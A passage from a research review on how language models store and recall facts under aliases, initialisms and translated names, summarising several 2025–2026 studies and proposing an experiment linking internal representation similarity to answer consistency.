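When the training data included several biographies for some people, the model also became better at answering questions about people with only one. It had apparently learned to attach facts to names in general, which could help with rare entities in ordinary training data. Mixing questions into the training data from the start also helped, and accuracy was 86.6% even when each person had only one biography.

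*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of biographies and also treats varied text as crucial for learning facts rather than memorising sentences. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) suggests that the variety can come later. Qwen2.5-1.5B first memorised 100 facts for each relation and then trained on some of them with one or ten ordinary prompts. When tested on all 100 facts with prompts it hadn't seen, it generalised better than after a single phase of training, especially when the second phase used more prompts. A model can therefore learn to express a relation in new ways from a sample of the facts. Learning that two names belong to one person is different, because a model can't work out who "Jack Back" is from knowing two names for Pelé.

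All of these studies varied the wording around the subject but used its full name in the test. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to teach a model facts under one alias and test it on another. Allen-Zhu and Li's method would suit such an experiment. Each invented person could have two unrelated names, with some texts that connect the names and others that state facts under only one. Varying the number of connecting texts would show how many a model needs before it applies facts learned under one name to the other. The order of the names in those texts might matter too. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning a model on "A is B" didn't teach it "B is A", so a model trained on "Jack Back is David Guetta" may not transfer facts between the two names equally well in both directions.

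### Whether internal similarity predicts a changed answer

No published study seems to have measured both how similarly a model represents two names for a subject and how it answers questions about the same ordinary facts when each name is used. Nishida and colleagues measured only answers and left internal representations to future work. Yan and colleagues measured keys, which are internal representations, but tested aliases only on edited facts.

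The results for different types of name fit the idea that similarity matters. Spelling variants were the most stable. Removing the full stops from "J. M. Coetzee", for example, leaves the last word unchanged, so the key at the last subject token probably changes little. An initialism usually shares no tokens with the full name. However, initialisms may also be more ambiguous and rarer in the training data, and either could explain their failures even if similarity plays no role.

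Yu and colleagues came close to a direct test. They compared the final token's hidden state at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B for the original question and its paraphrase. When the text included the model's answer, the distance between the two states was larger for paraphrases that caused an error. But the model's answer had changed for those paraphrases by definition, so the texts themselves differed more. To predict errors, the distance would have to be measured on the question alone, before the model answers. Even that distance wouldn't show whether the subject's representation was responsible, because the question's final token isn't the subject's last token.

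The most extensive evidence comes from comparing names in different languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* covers 12 models and 2,619 facts in 17 languages. For each of 136 language pairs, the study measured how often a model could translate the subjects' names and how often it recalled the same facts correctly in both languages. The correlation between these two rates was above 0.7 in every model. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the answer in either direction, it recalled the fact correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time.

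However, translation is a behavior, and a model could translate well between two names whose vectors are quite different. A model that has seen little Hebrew would also be bad at both translation and recall in Hebrew, which by itself would produce a correlation across languages. Being able to translate a name or answer was also far from enough for correct recall in both languages. Llama-3.1-8B could translate the name or the answer in at least one direction for more than 99% of the facts, but it recalled only 60% correctly in both languages.

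RedirectQA has the names and questions needed for a direct test. When a model answers correctly under the usual name, a researcher could measure the normalised whitened similarity between the keys for the usual name and the alias, then check whether low similarity predicts a wrong answer under the alias. The test would need to compare aliases of the same type and similar frequency, cover several layers, and report separate results for aliases that share the usual name's last token. If similarity still predicted errors after these controls, copying the usual name's vector into the alias's position could test whether the difference in representation causes them.
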